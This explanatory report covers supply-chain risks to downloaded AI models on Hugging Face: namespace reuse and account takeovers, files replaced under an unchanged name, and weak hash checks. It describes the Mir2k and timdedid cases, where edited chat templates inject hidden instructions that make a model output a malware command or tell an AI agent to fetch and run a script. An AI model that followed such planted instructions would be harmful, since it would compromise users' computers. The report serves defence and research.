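# Model names, changing repositories and the integrity of deployed AI models

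## How a model name leads to the files that run

A downloadable AI model is a set of files, but developers seldom handle the files directly. They write a short name such as Author/ModelName in a program, and a software library finds, downloads and loads the files. This usually works well, but the name identifies only where the files are stored. The name can pass to a new owner, and any owner can replace the files. A replacement may contain malicious code. Even a harmless one creates a problem for AI safety, because the files people run under that name may no longer be the ones researchers tested.

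A model hub is a website that stores and distributes models. The largest is Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy for about $12.9 billion (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). Each model on the hub has a repository, a versioned folder for its files. The security researcher Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Faisal dates this count to 26 November 2026 (*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026).

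### What a downloaded model consists of

A typical repository for a language model holds some or all of these parts:

- weights, the numbers that training produced, which take up nearly all the space
- a configuration file, which gives the shape of the network (how many layers, how wide) and the type of model the library should build
- tokenizer files, with the vocabulary and rules that cut text into the numbered pieces the network works on
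- a chat template, a small program that arranges the messages of a conversation into the single text the model reads
- Python code, where the library has no built-in support for the model's design

The parts of a model other than its weights also affect what it does. A runtime applies the chat template to every prompt, as Düzgün explains, so a person who edits the template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. A wrong tokenizer can turn a good model's output into nonsense. To check whether they have "the same model", a tester and a user therefore have to compare the whole set of files (the artifact), not just the weights.

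Parts of the artifact can also run code on the computer that loads them. Pickle, an older format for weights, can run code when a program loads it, while the newer safetensors format holds only numbers and their descriptions. Python files in a repository can also run if the user has turned on the trust_remote_code setting. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack that used this route. GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers, packs the weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template into one file.

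### Hashes and commits

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input, from a five-letter word to a weight file of many gigabytes, into 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Changing one letter gives an unrelated result. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 value, so in practice equal hashes mean identical files.

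Hugging Face's repositories run on Git, software that programmers use to keep track of versions. Each recorded state of a repository is called a commit. To compute a commit's identifier, Git hashes every file, writes a list of the file names with their hashes, and hashes the list. Then it hashes a short record that contains the list's hash, the identifier of the previous commit, the author, the date and a message. This final hash is the commit's identifier, and it has 40 hexadecimal digits because Git normally uses an older function, SHA-1. A change to any file produces a different commit identifier.

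People rarely type a 40-digit commit identifier, so Git also lets them refer to commits by name. A branch is a name that moves to the new commit whenever someone adds one to the branch; the default branch on the Hub is "main". A tag is a name for one commit, often a release, although someone with write access can delete the tag and attach it to another commit. The version a user asks for is called the revision. It can be a branch, a tag or a commit identifier, but only the commit identifier depends on the commit's contents.

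Git does not store the weight files themselves, because copying a Git repository normally copies every past version of every file, which for model files would mean gigabytes of unwanted old data. According to *Xet*, Hugging Face's documentation of its storage system, the large file sits in remote storage and Git keeps a small text file, called a pointer, in its place. The pointer contains the large file's SHA-256 value and size in bytes.

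A routine commit by Hugging Face, numbered 40ae562, changed the pointer to a zip archive of documentation. The hash in the pointer changed from one beginning 5c4ac8c8 to one beginning 2f092c39, and the size from 1,672,139 bytes to 1,674,092. Pointers to weight files work in the same way. If someone alters one number in a weight file, its SHA-256 hash changes, which changes the text of the pointer and therefore Git's hash of the pointer, the list of files and the commit identifier. The 40-digit commit identifier thus depends on the exact contents of the weight files, which can total hundreds of gigabytes, even though Git stores only the pointers.

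The company used to store large files with Git LFS, a common Git extension, but in August 2024 it bought the startup XetHub to replace that system. The new system, Xet, cuts files into chunks and uploads only the chunks that have changed. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, a Xet pointer keeps everything the old pointer held, including the SHA-256 value, and adds a second hash for finding the file in Xet storage. A commit identifier therefore still leads to the weights, as it did under Git LFS.

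### One call, step by step

Much of Hugging Face's documentation uses julien-c/EsperBERTo-small, a small language model for Esperanto, as its example. A developer who uses Transformers, the company's Python library, can load the model by calling the function from_pretrained with the model's name as the only argument. Transformers downloads the files through a second library, the client huggingface_hub. The files that the name leads to can change at several points between the call and the running model.

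Saraf and Balassiano, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that developers put the model name directly in their code. An attentive developer will notice an edit to their own code, but a person who runs somebody else's program may never see which model it loads.

The part before the slash, julien-c, is the namespace, which belongs to a user or an organisation. The Hub allows a namespace only one holder at a time, but the holder can change. Holders can delete their accounts, and Saraf and Balassiano found that a deleted name became available for anyone to register. An intruder who has taken over an account can also publish under its name. If the account has been deleted and nobody has registered the name again, the person loading the model gets a "not found" error (code 404 on the web). If a new holder has uploaded a model with the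 old name, the call succeeds and that person sees nothing unusual.

The part of the name after the slash, EsperBERTo-small, is the repository. Its owner can transfer it to another account, which changes its full name. The Hub then answers requests for the old name with a redirect, a response (code 307) that contains the new address, and the client follows it. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* includes a function that follows these redirects without warning the user, with a comment about renamed repositories. The redirect keeps transfers from breaking programs that depend on the model, but it also means that a developer can receive files from an account whose name appears nowhere in their code.

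The client next determines which commit to use. The call in the example doesn't specify a revision, so the client uses "main" and sends the Hub a short request about the file it needs. The Hub returns the current commit identifier and the file's hash, size and download address. Anyone who can write to the repository can change this response by adding a commit, and Hugging Face can also change it as operator of the site. The client replaces the old identifier in its records with the new one without notifying the user. If a file has changed, the user may see a progress bar for the new download, but it looks much like the one for any other download.

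A model's files do not all arrive in one request. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, users worked through the code that loads them. This is their reading, not a statement by the company. The library fetches the configuration file first, partly to get the commit identifier as early as possible, and then looks in the local cache for the other files from that commit. If a file is missing there, the usual download function requests it from the Hub by the original revision, "main", rather than by that commit. If the owner updates the branch in between, the user could end up with the configuration from one commit and the weights from the next. The interval is short, and no one in the thread reports this happening. A different function, snapshot_download, determines the commit once and fetches everything from it. The tokenizer usually comes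 through a separate call, which looks up the name again.

The files end up in the cache, a folder on the user's machine whose structure is described in Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*. One part of the cache records which commit each branch or tag pointed to when the client last checked. Another has a folder for each commit, with links to the actual files. The cache stores each file once under its hash, which is SHA-256 for large files and SHA-1 for the small ones that Git holds itself. In the documentation's example, the cache has two commits of EsperBERTo-small. Their README files differ, but both commits link to the same 321-megabyte weight file. A new commit identifier indicates that something in the repository or its history has changed, but the change may be only to the description.

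On the second call, a client given a full commit identifier returns the cached file immediately, without contacting the Hub. If the revision is "main", the client checks the Hub for the latest commit and downloads a file again if the owner has updated it, as Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* also describes. If it cannot reach the Hub, it uses the copy it last recorded for "main". Two computers running identical code can therefore run different versions of a model if the owner updates it while one of them is offline. The users have no reason to suspect this unless they compare commit identifiers.

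Anyone who can write to the cache folder can replace a file there, and on an ordinary load the client only checks that a file exists in the expected place, without hashing its contents again. The cache also keeps files that the Hub no longer offers, so people who have downloaded a malicious model still have it after Hugging Face disables the repository, as KIberblick's German article *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) warned.

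### What the client checks on download

A client could hash each large file it downloads and compare the result with the SHA-256 value. According to Hugging Face's source code, its function for ordinary web downloads only compares the number of bytes received with the expected size and raises an error if they differ. This check catches a broken connection but would miss a substitute file of the same length. The hash used as the file's name in the cache doesn't verify the contents either, because the client copies it from the Hub's response instead of computing it from the bytes received.

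Many downloads now go through Xet, which the client has used without extra setup since version 0.32.0, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. The client sends the file's Xet hash, receives a list of chunks and their addresses, and reassembles the file. Denis (2026), in *XET*, a draft specification of the protocol, defines hashes for individual chunks, bundles of chunks and the complete file. The draft recommends, but does not require, that software verify them "when possible". Hugging Face's Python code passes the hash and the expected size to a separate package, hf_xet, and does no checking of its own afterwards. Any hash check on this route must therefore happen inside hf_xet, and it is not possible to tell from the Python code whether one does.

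Users can check their files with the client's `hf cache verify` command, which compares files on the disk with the checksums on the Hub. It should find a damaged download or a file that someone has altered on the machine. It will not detect a bad file that the repository's owner has published, because the Hub lists the hash of whatever the owner uploaded. Detecting that kind of replacement requires a hash or commit identifier from before the change. Pinning, which means requesting a model by a fixed commit, is based on this idea.

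### Integrity, authenticity and safety

People who ask whether they can trust a model file may be asking any of three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

Integrity means that the files match a reference set, such as the files a developer released or those a laboratory tested. Hashes are the right tool for checking this, provided that the reference hash comes from somewhere an attacker could not also alter. A hash on the same page as the file offers little protection against someone who controls the page.

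Authenticity concerns who published the files. A namespace is weak evidence of this because it shows which account holds the name today, not who is behind the account or who held the name last year. A signature is stronger evidence because it connects the hashes of the files to a particular key or identity. Users can sometimes verify integrity without knowing who published the files. For example, if a stranger uploads an exact copy of a well-known model, a user who has the original developer's hash from a reliable source can confirm that the copy matches.

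A hash can show that a file is unaltered, but not that it is safe to use. In late November 2026 KIberblick checked a model on Ollama, another service that distributes models, and found that its SHA-256 value matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's analysis. Because the match showed that the model was an intact copy of that file, KIberblick could tell that it was dangerous without downloading it. A valid signature doesn't show that a file is safe either, since a model's real developer can sign a file that contains a security flaw or a model that gives harmful advice.

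Somebody has to inspect the files or test how the model behaves to get evidence of safety, and the result applies to the artifact they examined. If another user's files have a matching hash, that user can rely on the result for those files, but the hash doesn't cover the software that runs them or any instructions a company adds to the prompt. Converting weights from pickle to safetensors changes the file's hash even when every number in it stays the same, so a mismatch means that the old test results may not apply, but not necessarily that anything important has changed.

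## Old names claimed by new owners: Sberbank's renamed models and the tests on Google and Microsoft

Whoever takes over a model's name also gains the trust that people placed in its previous owner, since test results, instructions and code mostly refer to the model by name. Researchers have shown twice that a stranger could take over a name just by registering an account. In 2023, the security company Legit Security claimed a former account name of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. In 2025, Saraf and Balassiano of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team registered abandoned names and got Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to run their code.

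### The sberbank-ai account

Legit called the problem AIJacking, after repojacking, an older attack on code-hosting sites such as GitHub. In repojacking, an attacker registers the former name of a renamed account and waits for programs that still use it.

The researchers first renamed one of their own Hugging Face accounts, and the Hub redirected requests for the old name to the new one. When they then created another account, they found that the old name was available. The redirect works only while nobody else is using the old name. If someone else registers it and uploads a model or dataset with the same name as the original, programs that still use the old account name download the newcomer's version.

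Legit then searched for real accounts in this position and found tens of them. It worked from an incomplete record of the models Hugging Face had hosted in earlier years, and suspected the true number was much higher.

One of the accounts belonged to Sberbank, which had renamed it from sberbank-ai to ai-forever. Its models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. The name sberbank-ai was still free, and Legit took it over.

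The number of people this put at risk is hard to estimate. Legit wrote that AIJacking in general could affect tens of thousands of developers and researchers. The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* reported a much larger figure from Legit's co-founder, Liav Caspi, who said that hundreds of thousands of apps relied on the ai-forever models alone. That figure looks like the download count, which is a poor measure of apps because one automated job can download the same model every night. It also covers the whole account, although only programs that still used the old name were in danger.

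Legit advised Hugging Face to retire old names, as GitHub does for some repositories. Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism for popular names. The mechanism had missed sberbank-ai, and Hugging Face added the name to its blocklist by hand after Legit's report. Legit objected in *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (Security Boulevard, 2023) that nobody could manage such a list by hand in a field that moves so fast. Hugging Face declined to comment to The Information, and Legit never learned whether Hugging Face had changed the automatic mechanism.

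Hugging Face's official advice was to pin a revision. The download then fails after a takeover because the new owner's repository doesn't contain the requested commit. For developers who couldn't pin, Legit recommended replacing old model names with the current ones. A program that loads models from ai-forever no longer depends on who holds sberbank-ai, although it would be exposed again if the account were renamed again. Legit also recommended leaving the trust_remote_code setting off, which blocks one way for a model to run code but doesn't protect against a substitute model that gives different answers.

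### Deleted accounts and transferred models

Saraf and Balassiano published their study in September 2025 and called the problem model namespace reuse. They used an invented company, DentalAI, to describe two ways a name becomes available. Its model, toothfAIry, finds cavities in dental images, and other developers have built it into diagnostic tools.

Suppose DentalAI deletes its account and the model is deleted with it. Programs that request DentalAI/toothfAIry fail with a 404 error until a stranger takes over the name and uploads a substitute, and then they start working again. The outage gives developers a chance to find out what has happened, and some will switch to another model. Others may take it for a temporary fault and be relieved when the model appears to be back.

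Now suppose a larger company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, transfers the models to its own account and then deletes the old account. Programs that request DentalAI/toothfAIry keep working because the Hub redirects them to the new address. If a stranger then registers DentalAI and uploads a model named toothfAIry, the redirect stops and the same request returns the stranger's model. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* noted that this kind of takeover may draw less suspicion because no program fails at any stage.

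Sberbank's old name became free in fewer steps than DentalAI's. When Legit renamed its own test account, the old name was available without any deletion. A company that transfers its models one by one keeps the old account, and nobody else can register the name until the company deletes it. Dentalligence could therefore have prevented the takeover by keeping DentalAI's account, even if it was empty. Renaming a single model within an account is safer still, since the account name before the slash stays with the same owner.

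The table gives the result of a first download by name alone, with no revision specified.

| State of the name | Response from the Hub | Files the user receives | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original account and model are in place | Normal download | The owner's latest files | Nothing unusual |
| The owner has renamed the account or transferred the model, and nobody has claimed the old name | Redirect (307) | The owner's latest files, from the new address | Nothing, unless they check the address |
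| The owner has deleted the account and the model | Error (404) | None | The program fails |
| Someone else has claimed the name and uploaded a model under it | Normal download | The new holder's latest files | Nothing if a redirect was in place before; after a deletion, the program works again |

Redirects have not always worked this well. In 2022, after some models had moved from an account called KB to one called KBLab, a user found that an old name still worked in a browser and in Git but failed with from_pretrained. Developers fixed a related fault in Hugging Face's client that August, according to a July 2026 answer in the forum thread *How to change your username*. The fix helped people whose models had moved, but it also removed an error message that would have revealed the move.

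### The tests on Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry

Vertex AI is Google Cloud's service for building and running models. Its catalogue, Model Garden, includes many models from Hugging Face, which customers can deploy in a few steps. A green check mark next to a model's name means Google has verified that the model can run on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano found that several models in the catalogue still had the mark after their authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts.

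The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model with the same name as the original. It contained a reverse shell, code that makes the computer running it connect to an outside server and accept commands from there. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the reverse shell gave the researchers access to the endpoint environment, where the deployed model runs. They described this environment as a dedicated container with limited scope within Google Cloud, and they did not report reaching Google's wider systems from it. They afterwards removed the backdoor from the repository.

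Vertex AI must have fetched the files from Hugging Face after the takeover, since a stored copy of the original would have been unaffected. Google's check mark remained after the original model was gone, so customers would have seen a mark that Google gave to one set of files and received another set. A published safety evaluation can mislead people in the same way if it identifies the model only by name.

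The catalogue of Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developing AI applications, also offered several Hugging Face models whose account names anyone could register. Saraf and Balassiano registered one of those names, uploaded a model with a reverse shell and gained access to the endpoint when Azure deployed the model.

In this test the researchers gained the Azure endpoint's permissions, which they called an initial access point into the user's Azure environment. An intruder's next steps would depend on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to access. They did not report trying to go further, and they removed this backdoor too.

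These tests went further than Legit's work on sberbank-ai, which showed that the name of a widely used account was free and that a newcomer could take it. Saraf and Balassiano went from registering a name to running commands on a cloud provider's machine.

### Open-source projects and other catalogues

Saraf and Balassiano also searched public code on GitHub for references to Hugging Face models whose account names were available. They found thousands of affected projects, including some that were popular and some that belonged to prominent organisations, but did not name them. In some projects the model had disappeared, and requests for it would already be failing. In others the model had moved and its old account was gone, so the project worked normally and its users had no reason to investigate.

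The danger of a reference to a free name depends on where it appears. The researchers found these references in default settings, documentation, model cards and example notebooks. Those in default settings are the most dangerous, because the program loads the named model unless the user chooses another. A name in documentation has no effect until somebody copies it into a program.

The study gives neither a breakdown by type nor the total number of projects searched. Its "thousands" is good evidence that the problem is common, but readers cannot use it to calculate the share of all projects affected or the number of people at risk.

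Names can also spread from one catalogue to another. Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, offers thousands of models that came from Hugging Face, and Saraf and Balassiano found several with reusable names among them. They reported no takeover test on Kaggle. They were concerned that people who get a model from Kaggle or Vertex AI may never visit Hugging Face. These users see a familiar catalogue run by a company they trust, but not the account the model originally came from.

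The danger depends on when a catalogue fetches its files. If it made a copy while the original owner still held the name, a later takeover on Hugging Face doesn't affect that copy. If it fetches the files for each deployment, customers receive the substitute model as soon as it appears. If it makes its copy after the takeover, the substitute stays in the catalogue even if Hugging Face later removes the source.

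### What the companies changed

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, about seven months before they published. Google now scans the Vertex AI catalogue every day for orphaned models, meaning those whose authors no longer exist on Hugging Face. It marks any it finds as "verification unsuccessful", and customers can no longer deploy them.

The scan protects customers without requiring them to do anything, a considerable advantage over advising them to pin a commit. But because it looks for missing authors, it helps only if it runs before someone registers the orphaned name again. Google could cover the remaining cases by recording which commit it verified and deploying only that one, but Saraf and Balassiano do not say whether it does. They mention no similar scan for Kaggle.

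Microsoft's response is less clear. Saraf and Balassiano informed the company but didn't describe any action it took, and SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also mentioned only Google's scan. Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* reported that both companies had taken steps but gave no details of Microsoft's.

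However, Microsoft has changed how it handles some of these models. Microsoft (2025) announced in May, before the study came out, that Azure AI Foundry would offer more than ten thousand models from Hugging Face. It wrote that Hugging Face had scanned all of them, and that Microsoft would store certain models' weights on Azure so that customers could deploy them without connecting to the Hub. Hugging Face's *Microsoft Azure documentation* also mentions the scans and the stored weights.

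Hugging Face describes a stricter procedure for Foundry Managed Compute, a part of the platform. Microsoft downloads the weights once, checks them against the published model card (the model's description page) and keeps them in its own storage. It also inspects repositories for custom code and fixes or excludes any model that would need to run such code while loading.

Once Microsoft has stored a genuine copy, a new owner of the Hugging Face name can't change what Azure customers receive. This is stronger protection than looking for missing authors. The initial download is still vulnerable, because the model card is a file in the repository and a new owner could write one to match the new weights. Neither company links these measures to the Unit 42 tests, and Microsoft may well have planned them for other reasons, such as speed or customers' demand for private networks.

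### Hugging Face's rule on old names

Hugging Face controls the names and could solve most of the problem, but its current rule on reusing them is not public. In 2023 it told Legit that it retired popular names automatically. In 2025 Saraf and Balassiano could still register the deleted account names behind models in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues. Perhaps those models were not popular enough to qualify, or the mechanism didn't apply to deleted accounts. Neither report explains why, and Saraf and Balassiano wrote at publication that the risk still existed.

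Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains who may rename or transfer a repository. To move one between organisations, for example, a user needs administrator rights in the old organisation and at least write permission in the new one. These rules stop a stranger from moving somebody else's model, but the page has no rule on who may register an account name after its owner gives it up.

In July 2026 a forum user who did not work for the company looked for such a rule while answering a question about renaming an organisation. The user found a public statement that the Hub redirects requests when someone renames or transfers a single repository, but no equivalent promise for a whole organisation, and nothing on whether the Hub reserves the old name or for how long.

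Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) has no entry from 28 May to 30 June about the reuse of names. One change in that period lets developers publish models from automated build systems without storing an access token there. That gives thieves one fewer credential to steal, but it doesn't stop anyone from claiming a name whose owner has left. Hugging Face may have tightened its internal rules without announcing it, but developers can't check, so for now it is safer to assume that an abandoned name may be available.

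Users report that they can rename an account only once. The person who started the July thread got an error on a second attempt. This restriction reduces the number of old names each account can leave behind, but it would not have helped Sberbank, whose models were exposed after a single change from sberbank-ai to ai-forever.

### GitHub's retired names

GitHub has faced the same problem for longer, and its page *Renaming an organization* explains the rule. Once an organisation changes its name, anyone can register the old one. GitHub redirects requests for the organisation's repositories to the new name, but warns that a new holder of the old name can create repositories that override those redirects.

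It makes an exception for widely used code. GitHub permanently retires the combination of old owner and repository name if the repository is public and, in the week before the change, had:

- more than 100 clones (copies that people made of the repository), or
- more than 100 uses in GitHub Actions, its service for running automated tasks.

The rule also covers public repositories with an action listed on GitHub's marketplace, however much they were used that week. For public container images (packaged, ready-to-run programs), the threshold is 5,000 downloads.

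Sberbank's models would probably have met a standard like this. Legit found that Hugging Face's model pages dated from 2020, so the models' 250,000 downloads by October 2023 averaged at least about 1,250 a week. The comparison is rough because the downloads were spread over several models, a download is not quite the same as a clone, and the figure for the week before the name change is not public. Still, GitHub's thresholds are low enough to cover many little-known projects.

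The rule has its own gaps. A repository may have few clones in a given week and still be part of a widely used program. Smaller projects get no protection, even though an attacker targeting one company may care little about how popular a model is.

Banning all reuse of account names on Hugging Face would prevent some legitimate transfers. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, asked whether the "debian" account belonged to the Debian Project, which develops a free operating system. It did not, and Hugging Face transferred the name to the project. In another case, the user MaxwellMeyer had named a personal account PramaLLC and later wanted that name for a company, so Hugging Face's staff freed it by renaming the personal account.

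Hugging Face could reassign account names and still protect existing programs if it followed GitHub's approach of retiring the full combination of owner and repository name. Debian could still receive its account name, but nobody could publish under the exact names of models that the previous holder had offered there. A new owner could easily choose other names for its models, so Hugging Face could apply the rule to every public model, without a popularity threshold. Existing programs would then get an error instead of a stranger's files.

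Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at the software security company Sonatype, told Hackread that some other software distributors put a placeholder, called a "security-holding" package, under a deleted name so that no attacker can claim it. He regarded model namespace reuse as repojacking under a new label, which suggests that model hubs could borrow existing defences.

### Whether anyone has used this route

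Neither Legit nor Saraf and Balassiano documented a real attack through a reused name. They described only takeovers they had carried out themselves, and the press coverage of the Unit 42 study describes only demonstrations.

This is less reassuring than it may seem, because victims see no error when a redirect has hidden the change of owner, and they may never learn where their model came from. Hugging Face can presumably check its records for old names that someone re-registered and filled with models of the same names, but it has not published such a check.

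Both companies also had a commercial interest in the problem. Legit ended its report with an advertisement for a product that detects AIJacking, and Palo Alto Networks promoted its AI security assessments alongside its study. Their demonstrations are still convincing, and the responses support them. Hugging Face blocked sberbank-ai, and Google introduced daily scans. The companies' estimates of how common the problem is deserve more caution, because outsiders can't check the counts. Neither company published the full list of names it found, which was the responsible choice.

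In a more recent demonstration, researchers took over an account that its owner had never deleted or renamed. Researcher Alon Hertz disclosed the work on 17 November 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Google, NVIDIA и Intel используют инструменты с Kokoro*). It involved Kokoro-82M, a text-to-speech model with more than 180 million downloads and almost 13 million more each month. Its developer, known as Hexgrad, last updated it in April 2025 and had let an internet domain lapse. Hertz's team registered the domain and used it to reset the password of the developer's Hugging Face account. Hugging Face's systems did not flag the change of control as suspicious.

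The team published no altered model there. In a separate test on its own computer, the team changed Kokoro's weights in 87 seconds with an ordinary gaming graphics card, so that the model spoke different words from those in the text. The code, settings and voice file stayed the same. Antipov found no sign that anyone had distributed such a version. Hugging Face had not responded publicly when the article appeared.

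Neither Google's scan for missing authors nor a blocklist of retired names would have caught this takeover, because the hexgrad account existed throughout. Any new files would have appeared in the usual repository as an official update to Kokoro.

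## Files changed under an unchanged name: the Mir2k models of November 2026

A model's files can change while its name and owner stay the same. In November 2026 the owner of a Hugging Face account called Mir2k published two models and replaced their chat templates a few days later. People who used the same model name in the same week therefore got models that behaved differently. Düzgün found the models in a scan of the whole Hub and published the analysis on 27 November through Malspark, a security project.

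### Two uploads and two rewrites

Mir2k was a new account. Its owner created 14 repositories on 22 November and left 12 empty, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The empty repositories were named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B, and the owner could have filled them at any time.

The owner uploaded files to the other two repositories on 22 and 24 November. Both repositories held "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests, in the GGUF format. Each file contained a working language model followed by a hidden Windows program. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so it ignored the program and the models answered normally. The chat templates were clean at this stage.

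On 26 November the owner replaced both templates with ones that added a hidden instruction to every conversation. The instruction made the model begin each reply with a command. If a user ran the command on a Windows computer, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The program gave the attacker remote control of the computer and could steal saved passwords. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the program. Faisal reported that the owner replaced both templates again about nine hours later, with a version that could work on more computers.

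| Time of download | Hidden program | Chat template | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the upload until 26 November | Present | Clean | Normal answers |
| After the first rewrite on 26 November | Present | Contained the trigger | A command at the start of every reply |
| After the second rewrite, until removal | Present | Contained an improved trigger | A command at the start of every reply |

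It is unclear why the owner waited. A harmless template could have helped the models gain downloads and pass early inspections. But the owner may not have finished the trigger by the upload date, and the correction nine hours after the first attempt fits that explanation too.

Researchers already knew about the separate parts of the attack. Düzgün credits Pillar Security with showing in July 2025 that a GGUF template could carry hidden instructions. Other researchers later measured such attacks on 18 models. But Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker who put a program in the model file and switched on the template days later.

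### What a user could have noticed

A GGUF file includes its chat template, so each rewrite of the template produced a file with a new SHA-256 value and gave the repository a new commit identifier. A program that loaded the model from "main" through Hugging Face's client would have fetched the new file the next time it ran online. Anyone who had saved the old file in their own folder would have kept the clean template, along with the hidden program.

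The repository's history would have revealed little about what had changed, because for a file this large it shows only a new hash and perhaps a new size in the pointer. In a safetensors repository, the template usually has its own small text file, as Düzgün notes, so a reader can compare the old and new versions line by line.

Testing the model's answers on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, and the result would have been out of date a day later. Inspecting the whole file could have revealed the hidden program from the start, because the file continued past the end of the model data. Düzgün released a free tool that looks for such added data and for suspicious templates without running the model.

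Pinning a commit from before 26 November would have kept the trigger out but still left the user with a file that contained a hidden program. KIberblick therefore advised teams to check a version first, then record its commit and SHA-256 value and distribute exactly that file internally. ThreatRoundup recommended running the model with a template that the team has reviewed and ignoring the one in the file. That would have blocked Mir2k's trigger on any date, but it does not protect against altered weights.

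### Downloads and removal

The widely reported total of 2,428 downloads covers five models from two accounts, as counted on 27 November. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of them, about 80%:

- Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF had 1,488 downloads.
- Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF had 458.

The other 482 downloads were of three identical copies of one small model, which the owner of an account called timdedid had published on 21 and 22 November. Nobody has reported a later change to their files. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their template inserted a false instruction for an AI agent to download a script from another website and run it.

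The timdedid models show a limit of hashing. The website's owner, or an intruder, could replace the script without changing the model file. A user with a matching hash would have known which instruction the agent would receive, but not what would happen if the agent followed it. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

Düzgün's headline overstated the evidence by describing the downloads as "2400+ Victims". The number of infected computers is unknown. One person can download a file several times, and many people who downloaded a Mir2k model will never have run the command. The total also combines downloads from before and after 26 November, so it doesn't show how many copies had a working trigger.

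Accounts of the removal seem to conflict because they describe different days. Düzgün found all five repositories online on 27 November. Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them for breaking its content policy, and KIberblick used the Hub's API to confirm on 29 November that they were disabled. Hugging Face must therefore have acted on 27 or 28 November, between one and two days after the first rewrite.

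Faisal's headline gives 2,428 downloads before the removal, but the article has a later figure of 2,807 from a check on 28 November. Some of the 379 additional downloads may have come from researchers who had read the analysis. Neither figure includes Ollama, where a copy of a timdedid model had 173 downloads and was still available on 29 November.

The scan found just five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories, but it could detect only the methods it looked for, and it recorded the templates as they were on one day. If Düzgün had checked only the templates on 25 November, both Mir2k models would have passed.

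### How often ordinary models change

Many users would have had no reason to suspect a new version of a Mir2k file, because honest developers also replace files without changing the model's name. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this is.

They collected the records of 196,211 language models in March 2024 and kept the 52,227 whose original model (the base model) and size they could identify. All of these came from 299 base models, mostly through further training or quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save space.

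To find out how people name models, two of the researchers hand-sorted a sample of 384 names, each from a different owner. They divided the names into parts such as the base model, the size and the version, and found 148 combinations. The most common, at about 18%, was a single invented name with no further information.

A script then searched all 52,227 names for version numbers such as "v1" or "v1.2" and found them in only 6.64%. The true share is probably higher, because the script looked for the letter "v" and would have missed names like ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1, which the researchers mention.

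Even when a name had a version number, users could learn little from it about the size of the update. Ajibode and colleagues compared major versions (v1 to v2) with minor ones (v1.1 to v1.2). Major versions had more types of change on average, 31 against 10, but the researchers found no significant difference in the kinds of change. They concluded that developers often choose the numbers arbitrarily.

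To find changes within a repository, the researchers went through the commit histories and compared the hashes of the weight files. They counted each changed hash as a new version of the model, whether or not the owner had announced one. They found that 40.87% of the changes to weight files did not appear in the model's name or documentation.

This percentage is a share of changes, not of models, so it does not mean that two in five models changed without notice. A few repositories with dozens of updates could account for much of it. Some owners also upload intermediate versions during training, before anyone else depends on the model. The researchers also acknowledge that a new hash doesn't always mean new behaviour.

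The figure covers only weight files, although the researchers found that configuration changes consistently accompanied changes in performance. The study also excluded 1,497 models that required the owner's permission to download, including original releases in the Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral families. These are the kind of models that outside researchers are most likely to test for safety, and their developers may document changes more carefully than the average owner.

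The data are also more than two years old, and the Hub is much larger now, so the percentage may well be different today. Still, the study is good evidence that users can't rely on a model's name or description to learn that its weights have changed. The commit history records each change, but few people read it before they load a model.

Chat templates change for ordinary reasons too. Palo Alto Networks lists the history of a GGUF repository by the user TheBloke, and one entry reads "Corrected the Chat template". The entry does not include the name of the file or the effect on the model's answers. To find out whether an earlier test still applied, a user would have to compare the two versions or repeat the test.

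Users can receive different weights even when nobody has edited a weight file. The Hugging Face user FoolDev offered a model in two quantised versions, of 12 and 17 gigabytes, which can give different answers to the same question. People who requested the model through Ollama by name alone got the smaller one. FoolDev deleted the smaller file to make the larger version the default, and the same command then fetched the 17-gigabyte version. FoolDev explained the change in the commit message, but a person who only ran the command would not have seen it.

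### Changes by someone other than the owner

In all these cases the repository's owner made the change. An outsider can also alter files by gaining control of a service that has access to many repositories. *Silent Sabotage* (2024), by the security company HiddenLayer, described a weakness that could allow this.

Hugging Face ran a service that converted model weights from pickle to safetensors. When a user entered a model's name, the service loaded the old file and saved the weights in the new format, and a bot account called SFconvertbot proposed the converted file to the repository's owner. HiddenLayer found that a malicious pickle file could run code inside the service and steal the bot's access token.

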